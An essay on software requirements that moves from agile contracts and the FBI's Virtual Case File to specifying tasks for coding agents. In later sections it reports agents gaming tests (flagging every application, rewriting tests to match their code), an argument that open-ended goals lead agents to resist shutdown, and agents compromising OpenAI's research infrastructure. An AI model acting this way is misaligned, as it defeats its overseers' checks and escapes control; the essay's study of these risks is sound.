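A survey of 60 outsourced projects in Switzerland and Denmark examined individual agile practices. For each project, the client's sponsor rated the result and one of the vendor's engineers described the work, so no one who favoured a method could answer both sets of questions to make it look good. The more the two sides revised the requirements after trying early versions, the less well the finished software met the client's needs. This effect was strongest when the requirements were fairly certain and almost disappeared when they were very uncertain. Projects kept closer to their schedule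 and budget when client and vendor made important decisions together, especially if the requirements were uncertain.

Beck and other agile advocates expected clients who didn't know what they needed to gain from revising their requirements, but in this survey even those clients only avoided the loss. The vendors may have spent time on features that clients later dropped, or used the changes as an excuse for poor work.

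There are also reasons for doubt. Teams may revise requirements because a project is already failing. 82% of the projects were for public bodies, whose purchasing rules can make it hard to depart from the original specification. The survey covered only 60 projects and used a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%.

The time difference between client and vendor also matters. *Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (2026) reports that agile development was associated with more success and higher quality when the vendor was in a nearby time zone, but also with higher costs and more communication problems. When the time zones were far apart, agile projects had less success, lower quality and more scheduling problems. Time zone difference affected success more than the development method did. An agile team needs quick answers from its client, and a programmer in Bangalore with a question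 for a client in San Francisco may have to wait until the next day.

### The FBI's Virtual Case File

Open-ended payment can also leave a client with no working system. In 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to modernise its software for managing investigations, and the job grew into building a new system called Virtual Case File. The contract paid SAIC's costs plus a fee that depended on how the FBI rated its work.

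The US Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of the wider programme in February 2005, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project*. The FBI still had no usable case system after more than three years and about $170 million. The auditors blamed poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements, among other causes. FBI managers told them that the contract had set no specific completion milestones, no points for deciding whether to continue, and no penalties for delay. The FBI abandoned the system soon afterwards.

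The FBI's contract neither specified a fixed result nor included the limits that agile contracts use instead. The FBI could have stopped earlier, but nothing in the contract forced it to make that decision.

Whether a fixed price would have saved the project is less clear, because SAIC would have had to price requirements that the FBI was still working out, as Atos did for De Beers.

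## Whether a coding agent's task can be specified in advance

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks over many steps by reading, writing and running code. Anyone who gives it a task is in the client's position, and may be as unsure of the requirements as the FBI was. Many developers have responded by writing detailed specifications again, now for agents instead of vendors. Others think this repeats the main mistake of the waterfall method.

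### Specification-driven development

In specification-driven development, a person approves a written specification before the agent writes any code. GitHub, which hosts software projects, released a free toolkit for this called Spec Kit in September 2025. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) compares coding agents to "literal-minded pair programmers" who need unambiguous instructions.

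According to GitHub, Spec Kit divides the work into four steps: specification, plan, tasks and implementation. Each step produces a document that the agent uses in the next one, so a user can correct a misunderstanding in the plan before it reaches the code. By May 2026 Spec Kit worked with more than 30 coding agents, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal Vibe Coding* (2026). Amazon's tool Kiro uses a similar sequence of requirements, design and tasks.

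The steps resemble the waterfall method, but neither company expects the specification to stay fixed. Amazon admits in its introduction to Kiro that "requirements are usually uncertain when you start building". In another of its examples, a developer adds two lines to the requirements document, and Kiro creates a new task and updates the code. The older requirements stay in the document, so the agent is less likely to lose track of them than if they were scattered through a long conversation.

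Supporters also argue that skipping the specification only postpones the work. According to Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026), a user who makes a short, vague request tends to end up reviewing the result, explaining what was missing, asking for changes, rerunning the tests and finding the next gap. SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026), an interview with an Amazon engineer, discusses how engineers will spend more time defining problems and designing systems, and less time producing code.

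### The agile objection

Kent Beck objects that people who write the whole specification first assume they won't learn anything while building. Fowler (2026) quotes Beck in *Fragments* and agrees, arguing that nobody can write a worthwhile specification without experimenting. In *A Blast from the Past*, the programmer Tornhill also treats implementation as part of finding out what to build.

In Feedforward Member Podcast's *Unlocking AI Development* (2026), Beck compares AI models to a genie: "You get what you asked for, not what you wanted." A model that followed instructions more closely wouldn't solve this problem, because the instructions themselves may be wrong. Beck adds that people change how they work once they have a new program, and then need different things from it. When clients ask what they will get for their money, he answers that neither he nor they know.

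Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three of the new spec-driven development tools in September 2025. She reports in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) that Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. With Spec Kit, the agent correctly described some existing code, then treated the description as a request and wrote the same code again. She found the documents so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed the code.

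With the third tool, Tessl, she generated code several times from one specification and got different results. She had to keep making the specification more precise to get consistent code, which reminded her how hard it is to write a complete one.

These tools change quickly, so her trials are a poor guide to how they perform now. She also often writes some kind of specification before using an agent, and her main complaint is about writing so much of it up front. Both sides can therefore accept a page of instructions for a week's work, but they disagree about how much of a system to specify before anyone has tried any of it.

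### What cheap code changes

The earlier calculation about when to settle a feature helps show where the disagreement lies. Waiting is cheaper than deciding early when C < a / (1 − p), where C is the extra cost of a late change, a is the extra cost of early analysis, and p is the chance that the early decision is wrong.

Coding agents lower C because they can rewrite a feature in hours, and they lower a because they can draft the specification and question the client about it. In the earlier example, where one early decision in five was wrong, cutting the cost of analysis from $500 to $100 per feature would lower the limit for C from $625 to $125. A late change that used to cost $1,000 would still be worth avoiding if it now cost $200, but not if it now cost $50.

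So cheap code doesn't settle the argument for either side, because much depends on how far each cost falls. Part of C also has little to do with programming. If the bank changes its loan system after six months, it may have to retrain its clerks and correct letters it has already sent, even if an agent rewrites the code quickly.

The chance of a wrong decision, p, depends on what the client knows. The client may not yet know a requirement, may know it but not have written it down, or it may change later. AI helps more with some of these cases than with others.

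A coding agent helps most with unwritten requirements. It can go through thousands of unusual cases with a bank's staff and read old files to see how they handled each one. A loan officer who can't explain how she spots a forged payslip could give the agent a few hundred real and forged ones to study. Someone at the bank would still have to check the agent's conclusions.

AI lowers the cost of discovering unknown requirements, but the client still has to discover them. An agent could build five versions of the system in a day, each flagging a different share of applications. The bank's staff would then have to use each version for several weeks so the bank could see when they start ignoring the flags. Programming would be a small part of the cost, but the experiment would take almost as long as before.

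The business will change less during a short project than during a long one. If 2% of the specification goes out of date each month, as in the earlier example, about 22% is out of date after a year, compared with 3% after six weeks. A vendor that uses agents to finish in six weeks can therefore rely on an early specification more safely than one that needs a year. The bank will still need changes after the system goes into use.

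Thoughtworks tried having agents write all the code for an airline application during a week-long experiment. Rachel Laycock describes the experiment in a post on Fowler's *Recent Changes* page (2026). The team estimated that it spent about two-thirds of its time at the whiteboard, working out how the business operated and what to build next, and the other third on the tests and instructions that guided the agents. The product specialist submitted more feature code than anyone else.

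The result was only about 80% complete, and its automatic checks failed so often that the team had trouble trusting them. Thoughtworks repeated the experiment with a second team, but Laycock says they still don't know how much to design before an agent starts work. Their experience suggests that people still have plenty to decide when they no longer write code.

### Agents that can ask questions

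*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much a coding agent gains by asking questions. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance website Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, simulated by another AI model, for as long as it liked. It then had to build the software without further help, and succeeded only if its program passed every acceptance test.

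GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models, and Claude Opus 5 completed 63%. With 100 tasks, that difference is too small to show which model is better. Li and colleagues also tested two of the lower-scoring models when the agent could not ask questions, and when it had the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
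|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When they asked no questions, both models nearly always failed. Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between that performance and their performance with complete requirements. Even with complete requirements, they failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so better information alone would not have prevented every failure.

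Agents also misunderstood some of the answers. Li and colleagues tested each agent on 512 requirements. Depending on the model, the agent incorrectly described 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86–91% of the time, compared with 34–68% when its description was wrong. A client could therefore catch some mistakes early by asking the agent to explain the requirements back.

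This simulated client was much more helpful than most real ones. It had access to every requirement and was always available, and another AI model checked its answers for accuracy. Where the real client had changed its mind during the original job, Li and colleagues used only the final version of the requirements. The benchmark therefore shows that agents can recover requirements a client knows but has left out, but not how they would have coped with De Beers, whose staff were still deciding what they wanted.

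The original conversations suggest that one round of questions will often miss something. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation between client and freelancer. The rest came up later, when the freelancer may already have been writing code.

### Requirements that arrive in stages

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 61 tasks, each of which involved extending an existing program. Some agents received all the requirements at the start. Others received them in stages, and a third group also received reports of anything that didn't work. The final requirements and tests were the same for all three groups.

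| How the agent received the requirements | Average success, 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40% | 59% |
| In stages | 52% | 69% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64% | 72% |

The agents did worst when given the complete specification. This supports working in small steps, but for a different reason from Beck's. Feng and colleagues had fixed all the requirements beforehand, so their simulated client learned nothing from the early versions. The agents may have coped better with a few requirements at a time, or benefited from having several turns to work on the program. Feng and colleagues did not test a complete specification followed by reports of failures, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

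A client could therefore write a full specification and still give it to the agent in pieces. That would suit a bank whose payment messages follow a published format, but it wouldn't help one that doesn't know how many applications to flag.

The results also show that late changes still cause problems. When a requirement depended on new information, agents got it working at the first attempt in 77% of cases. But 11% of the requirements that had been working failed at a later check. When a stage failed its tests, agents fixed everything within two further attempts only 15% of the time. Beck's habit of rerunning every test after each change would reveal which requirements had stopped working, but someone would still have to fix them.

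Feng and colleagues only added requirements. *SWE-Shift* (2026) covers the harder case where requirements can also be withdrawn. In each of its 120 scenarios, something changes while the agent is working, sometimes the goal itself. To succeed, the agent has to meet the current requirements and keep whatever earlier work is still valid. If the regulator replaced its affordability test, for example, the bank's agent would have to remove the old rule for new applications but keep it in the records of loans already approved.

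### Tests as incomplete specifications

Developers usually judge an agent's code by running tests, so the tests become part of the specification. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, rose from 79% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. But each task comes with a description of the desired change, and the score shows only whether the code passes the tests. It gives little evidence about whether a client could have written a good description, or whether the tests cover everything the client cares about.

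Even professionals who try to write clear tasks often fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Some descriptions omit requirements or mislead the agent.

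The best models had reached 80% on this benchmark. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three software projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed their tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted.

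Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and no agent had a chance to respond to criticism, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about current agents. But it shows how much a test can leave out even when the problem is small. The human solutions in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average.

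An agent may also learn to pass the tests without doing the intended task. Developers commonly train coding agents by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing what they did in the attempts that passed, including any shortcuts. Suppose the bank accepts a system if it flags at least nine of ten known doubtful applications. An agent could pass by building a system that flags every application, which would be useless to the staff.

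Repeated attempts can make a test less informative even without such training. Suppose an agent builds 100 features. It gets 60 right, gets 8 wrong in ways the tests miss, and fails the tests on 32. Of the 68 that pass, about 12% are wrong. The agent then revises the other 32 until they pass, but half of them are still wrong. All 100 features now pass, and 24% of them are wrong.

A vendor with a fixed-price contract is similarly tempted to skip work that the acceptance test doesn't cover. The vendor does this to protect its profit, whereas an agent may do it because similar behaviour passed in training, but the result for the client is much the same.

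But a client has some protection against a vendor that it lacks against an agent. A vendor may avoid taking advantage of the client because it wants more work from them. If they go to court, a judge can consider what the specification was meant to cover, as Edwards-Stuart did in the De Beers case. An automatic test checks only what its author thought to include.

Vendors also can't normally rewrite the acceptance test, but an agent with access to the test files may be able to. In slides for Thoughtworks (2026), Matteo Vaccari warns that agents tend to write tests to match code they have already written, and sometimes change both together. In an article that Fowler summarises, he proposes that people write tests as customers would, using readable examples, and keep the examples in data files that are easier to protect from the agent. For the loan system, a file might list 200 past applications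 and what the bank's staff decided about each. Protecting the file would stop the agent from changing the expected decisions, but the file would still omit cases that nobody had thought of.

Checking code can also take more work than writing it. Fowler quotes the engineer Cindy Sridharan, who says about 70% of her daily AI usage goes to checking changes and 20–30% to creating them.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

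Some tasks, such as writing a computer-checked proof, have a test that covers almost every requirement. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

The theorem states that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

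a^n + b^n = c^n.

This one line is the specification, and it hasn't changed since the seventeenth century. A proof checker goes through every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the ones before, so an agent can fail repeatedly without doing any harm. Dozens of agents can also work on separate parts without having to trust one another, because the checker tests how the parts fit together.

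People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't, though both jobs are much smaller than reading the proof. The agents also had a known argument to work from, because mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s. And the test is exact only for someone who just wants a correct proof, because the checker can't test whether students can follow it.

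Most software falls somewhere between this proof and the loan system. Breunig (2026) found in *The Spec-Driven Development Triangle* that the best-known early projects in specification-driven development all relied on large existing test collections, such as those for the programming languages C and Python. People had built those collections over many years of using the languages. In one project, Anthropic spent $20,000 having 16 agents write a C compiler, but Breunig says it "didn't really work" despite the tests. A bank that orders a new loan system has no such collection.

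The bank could use part of the mathematicians' method. Once the regulator has published its affordability formula, an agent could write code to apply it and prove that the code always gives the result the formula requires. But the bank couldn't use a proof to find out how many applications its staff can review before they stop paying attention.

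## What can limit a coding agent when its task is not fully specified

The bank still wants its loan system, so anyone who sets an agent to work on it has to start with an incomplete task. One line of reasoning leads from there to a worrying conclusion:

1. People cannot specify much of the most valuable software work in advance.
2. An agent that does such work therefore needs an open-ended goal, such as making the system as good as possible.
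3. Competition therefore favours agents without limited goals, because they can take on the most valuable work.

An open-ended goal is never finished, so more time, money and access always help an agent pursue it. A capable agent with such a goal would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

The difficulties at De Beers, the FBI and the bank support the claim about specification. The inference from that claim to open-ended goals is weaker, because a vague task can still have an end. The bank doesn't know how many applications its system should flag, but it still wants work on that question to end.

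### Tools, agents and bounded services

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act will replace those that only advise. Google Maps users, for example, would rather be taken to their destination than given directions for driving there. An agent can also choose what to examine and which experiments to run, so it should learn more than a system that only answers questions. Gwern expects regulation and the fear of disasters to slow the change, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

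This is a strong argument for agents that act, but it doesn't show that their goals must be open-ended. A self-driving car acts without asking its passenger about every turn, and its job ends when it arrives.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argues that longer tasks require an AI to take more initiative, and that companies build agents because customers and investors want them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. If so, an agent could have goals beyond its task even if every user gave it a limited task.

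Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) rejects the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals, and traces that picture to an idealised model of human decision makers. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler described AI systems as performing tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". The online forum LessWrong defines an AI service in his sense as one that delivers bounded results within limits on time and resources.

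Work with vague requirements fits only part of this definition. The bank can specify the time and resources in advance, but not the result it wants. Drexler's account also works best when people can divide a job into separate services. A job like redesigning a whole loan system is hard to divide because whoever does it has to keep all the system's parts in mind. Still, the bank could give the whole redesign to one agent and require it to stop after a week.

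### Open results in contracts and in coding agents

Software vendors have built useful systems under agile contracts that limited the money and time but left the result open, so vague work doesn't require a goal without limits.

Users of coding agents can similarly cap the tokens or money an agent uses, or the time it runs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents with software that can end a run after a set time or number of rounds.

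Users can limit an agent's authority by choosing which files and tools it may use. In the same experiments, the agents that wrote code could change files, while the agent that managed them had read-only access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users can also put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

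A user can also ask for a plan before the agent writes any code, interrupt the agent if they don't like what it is doing, or set points at which a person reviews the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

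None of these limits requires the user to know what the finished program will look like.

### A vague request to speed up a web service

Suppose a company runs a hotel-booking website, and an engineer tells a coding agent: "The site feels slow. Please speed it up." She hasn't said which pages matter, how fast they should be, or what the agent must leave alone. She does set some limits:

- The agent may spend up to $200 on AI usage and must finish within a day.
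- It works on a copy of the site with invented guests, and cannot touch the live site.
- It must measure the problem and propose a plan before changing any code.
- She reviews each change after the tests have passed, and can stop the work at any time.

The agent asks which page guests complain about, and she names the search page. It finds that this page takes 2.0 seconds to load, and it proposes four changes.

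| Proposed change | Expected saving | Drawback | Engineer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an index that helps the database find rooms | 0.8 seconds | Slightly more storage | Approved |
| Shrink the pictures | 0.3 seconds | Slightly less detail | Approved |
| Save room prices for an hour instead of looking them up | 0.3 seconds | Guests may see old prices | Rejected |
| Rent faster servers | 0.2 seconds | $2,000 a month | Postponed |

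The two approved changes cut the loading time to 0.9 seconds and use $90 of the budget. The agent then offers to rewrite the search page, which would cost $100 and save about 0.1 seconds. The engineer decides that the page is fast enough and ends the job with $110 unspent.

She never wrote a full specification. She knew old prices were unacceptable but hadn't thought to forbid them, and she recognised the problem as soon as she saw the plan.

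The engineer had to control the agent's authority as well as its spending. An agent optimizing only for loading time would have made all four changes and reached 0.4 seconds, which looks like a better result. The $200 cap would not have stopped it from saving old prices, because that change costs little to write. Nor would the cap have limited spending on servers, because it applied only to AI usage.

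METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows another weakness of time limits. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed only about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

The task had no fixed result, but it ended when the time limit ran out. However, the better model achieved more in eight hours. A manager who sets a one-day limit because little can go wrong in that time would need to reconsider it whenever a faster agent arrives.

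### How long agents run and when people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September.

As people gained experience with the agent, they more often let it run without approving individual actions, but they also interrupted it more often. New users let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to monitor its work and step in when they see a problem, rather than check every step.

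The table shows the most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical facts or corrections | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
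| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent often asked the user to decide what the task had left open. Almost half of its stops were to offer a choice or clarify the request, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Claude itself classified the reasons for these stops, and Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

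These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and users have since given agents larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users now manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

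OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how the company's staff use agents and where the agents still perform unevenly. According to The Rundown AI, the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day.

The same report estimates how often agents completed tasks without any help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
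|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of this improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A manager could sensibly leave an agent alone for longer when it is monitoring training runs than when it is doing this kind of coding.

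In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and agents did very little high-level planning.

So agents have taken on longer and less supervised work, as the argument from competition predicts. But most of this evidence concerns tasks a person chose, and an eight-hour task can have as definite an end as an eight-minute one.

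Agents have also exceeded their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with much stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused one type of training on the latest models it intended to release. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on limits to an agent's authority, because writing down what an agent may access does not ensure that it accesses nothing else.

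### Limits on the work and limits on the aim

A critic could accept everything about budgets and reviews and still object that they leave the agent's aim alone. Let g be the improvement in the booking site's speed and c the cost of the work. The engineer could give the agent any of three instructions:

- Make g as large as possible.
- Make g as large as possible while keeping c below $200.
- Stop once g reaches 1.0 second, and keep c below $200.

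The first instruction is open-ended. The second limits spending, but the agent still has a reason to save old prices, rewrite the search page and spend the whole budget. Only the third sets a goal the agent can reach. With that instruction, the agent would have stopped after adding the index and shrinking the pictures, which together saved 1.1 seconds.

The engineer couldn't have chosen a sensible target before anyone measured the site, but she could have chosen one when she approved the plan. Some clients and vendors do something similar when they agree on an acceptance test just before starting each feature. This can turn a task with vague requirements into a series of tasks with clear endings.

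This answers the objection only if the agent adopts the aim the engineer gives it. A target of one second would not control an agent that had learned in training to seek some wider goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the July incident as a reason to worry about this. The danger they describe would then come from how developers train agents, so specifying tasks more precisely would not remove it.

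A series of limited tasks can also become unlimited work if the engineer renews the agent's job every morning without checking the results, much as a client can keep paying for one time-box after another.

### The cost of supervision

Supervision takes up the time agents are supposed to save. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show why this matters more as agents get faster. If people account for half the time a process takes, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however good the AI becomes.

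Suppose that checking takes up a tenth of the time of a job, and an agent does the rest k times as fast as a person. The whole job then goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/k)

times as fast as before. An agent that works twice as fast as a person makes the job about 1.8 times as fast, and dropping the checks would improve this by only 22%. An agent that works 20 times as fast makes the job about 6.9 times as fast, but without checks it would be more than three times faster again. The temptation to drop the checks therefore grows with each better model.

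OpenAI's researchers already have little time to check their agents' work. If a researcher's agents work a total of 5.7 days for each day she works, she can spend at most about ten minutes checking each hour of their work, even if she does nothing else.

Frequent approvals may not provide much protection. Anthropic reports that users who have to keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Its usage study found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where there are more steps to approve. Carefully reviewing the plan and the finished work may be better than glancing at each command in between.

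Reserving approval for actions that nobody can undo also helps. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample.

A company that checks its work can outcompete one that checks less. If a one-hour review prevents a fault in one job out of 50, and each fault would take 100 hours to repair, the review saves an average of two hours of repair. A competitor that skipped it would soon be slower. The pressure to skip it is strongest when someone else would bear the loss, for example if wrong prices would lose money for guests rather than the booking company.

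OpenAI saw a small example of this pressure in August, when it restricted work with its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59%, and about 85% of the lost share went to other models. The restrictions were a burden, and researchers responded by moving to models with fewer of them. But they could not ignore the rules for Astra, because the company enforced them.

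### What fills the gaps in an instruction

An agent has to make some decisions that nobody mentioned, however carefully a person sets its limits. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with the gaps in contracts. In its example, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract looks complete, but it doesn't specify what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

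An ideal contract would state what each side must do in every situation. Economists have long argued that people can't write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons why developers can't write a complete reward, the score used in training to measure how well an AI system has done. They call errors in the reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, when OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game, it rewarded the system for points, and the system learned to circle around collecting them without finishing the race.

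Contracts still work because people, including judges like the one in the De Beers case, fill the gaps with law and shared customs. A vendor building a loan system knows it may not delete the bank's old records to make searches faster, even if the contract never mentions them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can use these outside rules as people do.

The paper dates from 2018, before language models had learned so much from human writing. A current coding agent can usually recognise that guests should not see wrong prices. But it may not act on a custom it knows, particularly when its instructions call for something else.

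Srinivasan and colleagues tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program that met the first goal had to treat at least 27 people. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14. Nobody told the agents which goal mattered more, so they had to choose.

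Agents working alone generally chose to catch more sepsis cases than teams did. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than lone agents did. The teams' share was about 35 points lower with two other models, but no more than about 5 points lower with the remaining two.

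The teams tested the complete program less often, so they noticed its failures less often, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Each programmer kept to its own part, and none took responsibility for the whole.

The agents had an unclear task and caused harm by interpreting their own parts of it too narrowly, which is the opposite of the problem in the inference about open-ended goals. Strict limits on authority can therefore also be dangerous if every agent assumes that another will deal with a problem.

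Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, this remedy brought most models' results close to those of a single agent, but it only partly worked for one model.

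The remedy combines a fuller specification with broader authority for one agent, so tighter limits are not always safer. The remedy still has to be tested on other companies' models, since all five models came from Anthropic. A single agent's choice was only a standard for comparison, and the hospital might have wanted a different balance between missed cases and cost. It could have found this out by making the agents stop and ask.

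### Agents have no fee to lose

The comparison with contracts is least reliable in explaining why anyone respects a limit. A vendor does so because it wants to make a profit and win more work. A coding agent earns no fee, so a budget can cut it off but can't give it the same reason to be careful, and sharing the cost of an overrun with it would achieve nothing.

An agent gains nothing from the bill, so it doesn't invent extra hours, or bid low and then charge heavily for changes, as a contractor might. The company that sells the agent may profit from heavy use, but that conflict is between the client and the company.

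Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it. A conflict arises if the reward used in training differs from what the designer wanted, as it did in the boat race.

An agent's behavior depends largely on its training, which its user normally can't change. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but a bank that buys access to the model has to test how well this works on loan applications. The bank also can't rely on other copies of the same model for a second opinion, since they may all make the same mistake.

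Withholding access can limit an agent more firmly than a contract limits a vendor. A vendor can abandon a contract and pay damages, as Atos did, but an agent that was never given the password to the live booking site can't change the site just by deciding that the change would be useful. This protection depends on the company's security, as OpenAI found in July.
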